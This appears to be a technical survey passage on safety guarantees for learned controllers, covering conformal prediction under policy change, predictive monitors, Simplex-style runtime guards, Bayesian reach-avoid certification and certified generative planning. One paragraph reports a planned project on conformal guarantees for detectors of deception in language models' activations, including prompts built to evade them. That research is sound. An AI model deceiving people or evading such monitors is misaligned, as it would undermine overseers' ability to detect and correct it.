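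Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, correct for a new controller by reweighting the old data. They predict a region that should contain the future positions of several agents after one of them changes its policy. Each calibration run gets the weight

w = ∏ π_new(a_t | x_t) / π_old(a_t | x_t),

which compares how likely the two policies were to choose the run's actions a_t in the states x_t. If the new policy brakes with probability 0.6 where the old one braked with probability 0.3, a run with two such braking actions counts four times. The behaviour of the plant and of the other agents is the same under both policies, so it cancels out of the ratio.

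They tested this on three simulated racing cars, predicting all three positions four time steps ahead with a target coverage of 95%. One car's old policy took a random action 20% of the time, and its new policies did so 30% to 70% of the time. At 70%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 92.99% of the new runs and the weighted version covered 95.51%. The weighted version used a threshold about 10% larger, which made its regions larger. Calibrating on data from the new policy itself gave 94.16%, so the change of policy accounts for only about one percentage point of the ordinary version's shortfall.

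The effects were larger in a second test, with three agents moving among landmarks, where ordinary conformal prediction lost up to 20 percentage points of coverage. The weighted version kept its 95% coverage when the new policy replaced its normal choice with a fixed action up to 20% of the time, but fell below 95% at higher rates.

The correction has drawbacks. The new run has its own weight, but its score is unknown, so the method treats the score as infinite. If the new run's share of the total weight exceeds the permitted error rate, the region becomes unbounded and is useless as a prediction. This happened for up to 6.6% of the test cases with the landmarks. The new run's weight also depends on future actions. Kuipers and colleagues estimate the largest plausible weight by simulating futures with a learned model, and an estimate that is too low makes the region too small. In the racing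 test they used the true simulator for this step, which made the task easier.

The old policy must also have some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. A neural network that always chooses the same action in a given state does not meet this condition unless engineers add randomness. The theory also assumes that the controller changes only after the observed part of the run. Once the new controller has run for a while, the observed states also come from a new distribution, and these weights do not correct for that.

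Another response is to calibrate separately for different kinds of behaviour. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, give the example of a car at a junction where turning is safe and driving straight on is not. A single interval for the margin would stretch from well below zero to well above it and be of little use for judging either choice. A monitor can also meet its overall coverage target while failing in rare cases. If 5% of runs are right turns, its intervals could miss the margin in all of them and still cover it in 90% of runs overall.

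Their method trains a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into samples, to produce possible future runs from the current state. A classifier sorts these runs into modes such as "left", "right" and "straight on". The monitor computes an interval for each mode and corrects it with calibration runs from that mode, so the 90% applies to each mode separately. Changing the requirement means recalibrating the monitor but not retraining the diffusion model.

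The four case studies are a signal that can settle at three levels, a robot among obstacles, and two versions of a road junction. The training sets contain 3,000 runs, and the calibration sets contain 600 starting states with 300 runs each. The paper reports substantially narrower intervals than those from a version that ignores modes. The guarantee holds for the modes as the classifier defines them, so a learned classifier that mislabels runs can reduce coverage of the true modes.

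When a pedestrian or another car appears, Cairoli and colleagues add it to the requirement, simulate its possible movements with another generative model, and recalibrate. This restores exchangeability only to the extent that the simulated movements match real ones.

Small disturbances to the monitor's input are easier to handle, because a limit on their size is enough to bound their effect. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network verifier to bound the predictor's output over all inputs within a distance ε of the observed one. These bounds are used either to widen the interval during operation or to compute worst-case scores during calibration. In one task, the predictor estimated the total reward in a game with three agents. At ε = 0.04, the two versions raised coverage from 74.5% to 98.5% and 96.6%, and made the intervals 74%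 and 64% wider. The method works only for networks that a verifier can bound tightly, and it does not cover a change of controller, because it assumes that the undisturbed inputs are still exchangeable with the calibration data.

In the project that began with the 2025 grant, Paoletti and Osvaldo Simeone plan to apply conformal guarantees to detectors that look for deception and other misaligned behaviour in a language model's internal activations. According to King's College London, the detectors would give a range that contains the model's true deception score with a chosen probability, even for prompts designed to evade them. Paoletti says the work is needed because policymakers cannot legislate confidently on such behaviour unless it can be detected reliably.

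## Building controllers that are certified or guarded

An alarm from a predictive monitor is useful only if something can still keep the plant safe. An older design, the Simplex architecture, provides a simple backup controller that engineers have proved safe. A more capable but unproven controller normally runs the plant, and a decision module switches to the backup before the plant reaches a state the backup could not handle. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, including Paoletti, 2019) adapts this design to neural controllers. It retrains the network while the backup runs the plant and then returns control to the network automatically, whereas in the original design someone has to re-enable the main controller by hand.

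### When the backup takes over

A state is recoverable if the backup, starting from that state, can keep the plant safe forever. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows s after action a, and let β(s) be the backup's action in s. The recoverable states form the largest set R that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R.

The decision module checks every action a that the network outputs. If f(s, a) lies outside R, the backup acts instead. A plant that starts in R therefore always stays in R, whatever the network outputs.

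One of the test systems is a simulated rover that drives to a target among obstacles. It has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and measures distances with 32 sensors. Its backup controller brakes to a stop, turns to a safe heading and drives on. The braking distance from top speed is 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 m. Phan and colleagues add a clearance of 0.2 m, plus 0.01 m for parts of obstacles that stick out between the sensors' lines of sight. At top speed, a state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away. At half that speed, 0.26 m is enough. The decision module simulates the network's action for one step of 0.1 seconds and switches to the backup if the distance would fall below the limit.

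The network regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five steps at top speed, and it prevents rapid switching back and forth. For other systems, the module simulates the network for ten steps and returns control if none of them would trigger a switch. The return rule does not affect safety, because the module continues to check every action. (The paper's general formula for the distance rule uses the farthest state that would trigger a switch, although it needs the nearest one. The rover's own rule is correct.)

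### Retraining while the backup drives

While the backup controls the rover, the network continues to output actions, but the rover does not execute them. A simulator computes where each action would have led, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the network. The reward is −20,000 for an action that would trigger a switch and 10,000 for reaching the target. Every other action gets a smaller penalty that grows with the distance to the target.

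Phan and colleagues tested these penalties on a pendulum balanced on a cart. A network trained with the backup's action in place of each unrecoverable one proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. Keeping the unrecoverable actions as training examples and penalising them reduced this to zero.

They ran the guarded rover from 10,000 random starts. The backup took over in 456 runs and was in charge for 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update. They then tested the network without the guard on 1,000 starts and ended a run as soon as the network proposed an unrecoverable action:

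| Network | Reached the target | Proposed an unrecoverable action | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 865 | 100 | 35 |
| After 20,000 retraining updates | 872 | 79 | 49 |
| After 50,000 retraining updates | 907 | 43 | 50 |
| After about 71,000 retraining updates | 970 | 8 | 22 |
| After 3 million more updates of the initial kind | 879 | 78 | 43 |

Measured by the number of updates, retraining near the switching boundary appears much more efficient than ordinary training (last row), but the retrained network also had a lot of new data. The rover recorded a sample at every step of all 10,000 runs, or more than a million samples at around 140 steps per run. The 12 obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout training and testing.

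The second main test was an artificial pancreas that controls insulin between meals. Its backup turns the pump off, because a controller cannot take back insulin already given. A state is recoverable if glucose will stay above 4 mmol/L with the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained the first network. All 1,000 of its test runs ended in an unrecoverable state, but none did after retraining. This shows that retraining can repair a poor controller, but gives little evidence of how much it would improve a good one. The paper reports 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that 250 runs led to retraining. The guard protects only against low glucose, since turning off the pump cannot bring high glucose down.

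### What the guard depends on

The retrained rover network still proposed an unrecoverable action in eight of 1,000 runs, so it needs the guard. The guard depends on a correct model of the plant. If the rover's brakes delivered only 0.8 m/s², it would need 0.4 m to stop from top speed, and the 0.41 m limit would leave almost no clearance. Retraining would not correct this error, because the simulator uses the same model. Phan and colleagues left mismatches between the model and the plant to future work.

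They also assume that both controllers observe the full state. For the pancreas, this includes the insulin concentration in the blood, which a glucose sensor does not measure. An error in estimating it could make an unrecoverable state look recoverable. Finally, the proof that the backup is safe has to be correct.

A later paper, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), relaxes the requirement for a proven backup. The main controller proposes an action, and the backup proposes a series of commands that starts with it. The decision module checks whether this series would keep the plant safe even if its last command repeated forever. If so, it stores the series and executes the first command. If the check fails or takes too long, it continues with the last series that passed. The plant stays safe whatever the two controllers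 do, provided it starts with a safe series and the checks are correct. In a simulation with 15 F-16 aircraft, neural controllers alone caused a collision, while the guarded system kept all the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart. The checks still need an accurate model and must run fast enough to be useful.

Other work tries to make the guard less restrictive. A small recoverable region forces the backup to intervene often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* by switching between several backups and constructing their safe regions while the system runs. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) describes a network that keeps learning on the real plant to address differences between the simulator and reality.

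Partial observation remains a problem. Engineers would like the safety argument to rest on the guard alone, so that they can retrain or replace the network without repeating the argument. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a widely used way of certifying guarded systems violates the conditions for such an argument. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues nevertheless propose a Simplex layer for systems that include large language or vision models, partly because direct verification of such models scales badly.

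### Certifying a policy on a learned model

If nobody has an accurate model of the plant, engineers can learn one from data. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) does this with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Each setting of the weights is a hypothesis about how the plant responds to actions, and the data determine how probable each hypothesis is. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) extends the method. Paoletti co-authored both papers.

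The system must reach a goal region within N steps without first entering an unsafe state. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. At the last step, V_N(x) is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. At earlier steps, V_k(x) is 1 in the goal, 0 in an unsafe state, and otherwise the average of V_(k+1) over the possible next states. Computing V_k backwards from step N gives the probability of success at the start.

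The average is too hard to compute exactly for a Bayesian network, so the method divides the state space into small cells and computes a lower bound for each cell. Suppose that weights with a total probability of 0.7 lead from every state in a cell to the goal. Weights with probability 0.2 lead to cells whose own bound is 0.8. The method cannot establish anything useful about the remaining 0.1, so it counts them as zero. The bound is then

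0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.86.

To find these probabilities, the method samples weights, draws a small box around each sample, and uses bound propagation to enclose every next state that the cell and the box allow. It then adds up the probabilities of the boxes that lead to good cells. The simplest version uses a single threshold and gives a lower result. In the example, a threshold of 1 would give a bound of 0.7, and a threshold of 0.8 would give 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

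The plant model also includes random noise. For each state variable, the method considers only a range that contains the noise with probability 0.99, and multiplies the bound by 0.99. With four variables, this reduces a bound of 0.86 to about 0.83. The reduction applies at every step, so the bound for a state ten steps from the goal cannot exceed 0.67.

The model draws new weights at each step, although a real plant usually follows the same laws throughout a run. Redrawing can make the result too optimistic. For example, the data may leave two equally likely hypotheses, that the plant drifts 0.2 to the left at every step or 0.2 to the right, with any state more than 0.7 from the start being unsafe. In the model, the drifts usually at least partly cancel, and a four-step run is safe with probability 0.875. A plant that keeps drifting in one direction is certain to be unsafe after four steps.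 Redrawing can also make the result too pessimistic. If one of ten equally likely hypotheses causes an immediate failure and the others never do, a plant with fixed laws is safe with probability 0.9, but the model gives a probability of only 0.35 over ten steps.

### Choosing actions that raise the bound

The same backward calculation can produce a policy. For each cell and step, the algorithm tries a set of actions and keeps the one with the highest bound. When there are too many cells or actions for this, Wicker and colleagues train a neural network for each step instead. (The printed theorem for this step multiplies each probability by the upper end of its interval of success probabilities, but a valid lower bound requires the lower end.)

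The 2023 experiments use a simulated puck with two position and two velocity variables, which has to move around obstacles. Wicker and colleagues first trained a policy by reinforcement learning and then replaced its actions with the ones that gave the highest bounds. The table shows the results before and after this change:

| Obstacle layout | Average lower bound | States with a bound above zero | Successful simulated runs |
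|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 0.212 → 0.789 | 63.9% → 80.8% | 78.9% → 94% |
| Three obstacles | 0.192 → 0.597 | 48.4% → 62.4% | 80.5% → 94% |
| Zigzag | 0.189 → 0.710 | 19.3% → 91.0% | 81.5% → 100% |

The paper counts a state as certified if its bound is above zero, so a certified state may still have a very low guaranteed probability of success. The averages are more informative, but one of them looks too high. With one obstacle, the certified states have an average bound of 0.789 / 0.808 = 0.976, while the noise factor limits every state outside the goal to 0.96. Either a large share of the certified states are in the goal, or the experiments left out the noise factor.

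The 2021 experiments compared the bounds with simulations from states near the goal. For a puck without obstacles, choosing new actions raised the average bound from 0.44 to 0.96 and the simulated success rate from 74% to 99%. For a hovercraft, the bound rose from 0.67 to 0.97, while every simulated run succeeded before and after. The bounds can be much looser in harder cases, such as directly behind an obstacle, where the bound was zero although simulated runs reached the goal.

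The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each variable is divided into 20 intervals, four variables give 160,000 cells and eight give 25.6 billion. Certifying 50 steps for the four-variable puck took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and choosing new actions took eight hours. For a simulated robot car with more than 20 variables, Wicker and colleagues checked only that the next action would not move the car away from the goal.

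The main weakness is that the probability holds under the learned model, which may not describe the plant accurately. An overconfident model can even produce a higher bound. Wicker and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the distribution over weights. For the initial policy with one obstacle, variational inference, which tends to underestimate uncertainty, gave an average bound of 0.399. The more conservative method gave 0.212, although both models described the same puck. A high bound is therefore meaningful only if separate evidence shows that the model predicts the real plant well.

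### Restricting a generator to proven plans

A controller can also plan a whole path in advance. Some recent planners use generative models, which turn random numbers, called the latent input, into a path. These models learn from examples and can produce paths that break the rules even when no example did. Guidance, a common remedy, searches for latent inputs whose paths have a high satisfaction margin, but it does not guarantee that the final path follows the rules.

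In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025) add a proof that the generated paths meet the requirement. Their algorithm starts from a latent input found by guidance and draws a small box around it. A neural network verifier then tries to prove that every input in the box produces a path that meets the requirement. After each successful proof, the algorithm enlarges the box and tries again, until the proof fails or the box would overlap another one. It repeats this from several starting points and keeps the largest proven boxes. The generator then draws its latent inputs only from these boxes, so every path it produces meets the requirement. The generator needs no retraining.

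The original probabilities keep their proportions within the boxes. If one box had a probability of 0.03 and another 0.01, the restricted generator uses the first for 75% of its paths and the second for 25%.

Giacomarra and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce outputs that a second network cannot distinguish from real examples. The table shows the share of generated paths that met the requirement:

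| Task | Original GAN | Guidance | Certified guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Left turn at a junction | 27% | 72% | 100% |
| Obstacle course | 11% | 96% | 100% |
| Drone in a city | 47% | 99% | 100% |

The 100% in the last column follows from the proof. Ordinary guidance also reached 100% in the maze, but only on the sampled paths. After verification, the restricted generator produced 200 acceptable paths in about half a second, while guidance took about 20 minutes because it runs a new search for each path.

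Certification reduces the variety of the paths. In the maze task, the latent input has about 24 dimensions, so a box that extends 0.1 in each direction contains less than 10⁻²⁶ of the original probability, and the algorithm builds at most 20 boxes. The certified paths were still more typical of the original generator than the guided ones, as measured by the likelihood of their latent inputs.

Diffusion models were much harder to verify because they remove noise in several steps, and the verifier has to follow all of them. One round of verification took about 120 minutes, compared with two minutes for a GAN, and each box needs several rounds. To make verification possible, Giacomarra and colleagues used only six denoising steps, removed the randomness between them, shortened some of the paths and loosened the requirements. Even so, they could not run the city task, where a diffusion model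 needs a larger latent input. Verification time grows exponentially with the size of the model and its latent input.

### From a safe plan to a safe run

Certified guidance proves that the planned positions meet the requirement, but not that a vehicle can follow them. The training examples came from a path-planning program, not from recordings of real vehicles, and the proof does not account for momentum, wind or worn brakes. The proof also covers only one starting condition at a time, and it checks the path only at separate points, so a path with widely spaced points could cut the corner of an obstacle between two of them.

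A satisfaction margin can close part of this gap. If a plan stays at least 0.5 m from every obstacle and a second controller always keeps the vehicle within 0.3 m of its planned position, the vehicle stays at least 0.2 m from every obstacle. The method proves that a plan meets its requirement but not by how much, so engineers would have to enlarge the obstacles by 0.3 m before running the verifier. They would also have to prove the 0.3 m limit for the closed loop of the second controller and the vehicle. If wind can push the vehicle 0.6 m off course, the certified plan no longer rules out a collision, and safety depends on a guard that can still stop the vehicle in time.
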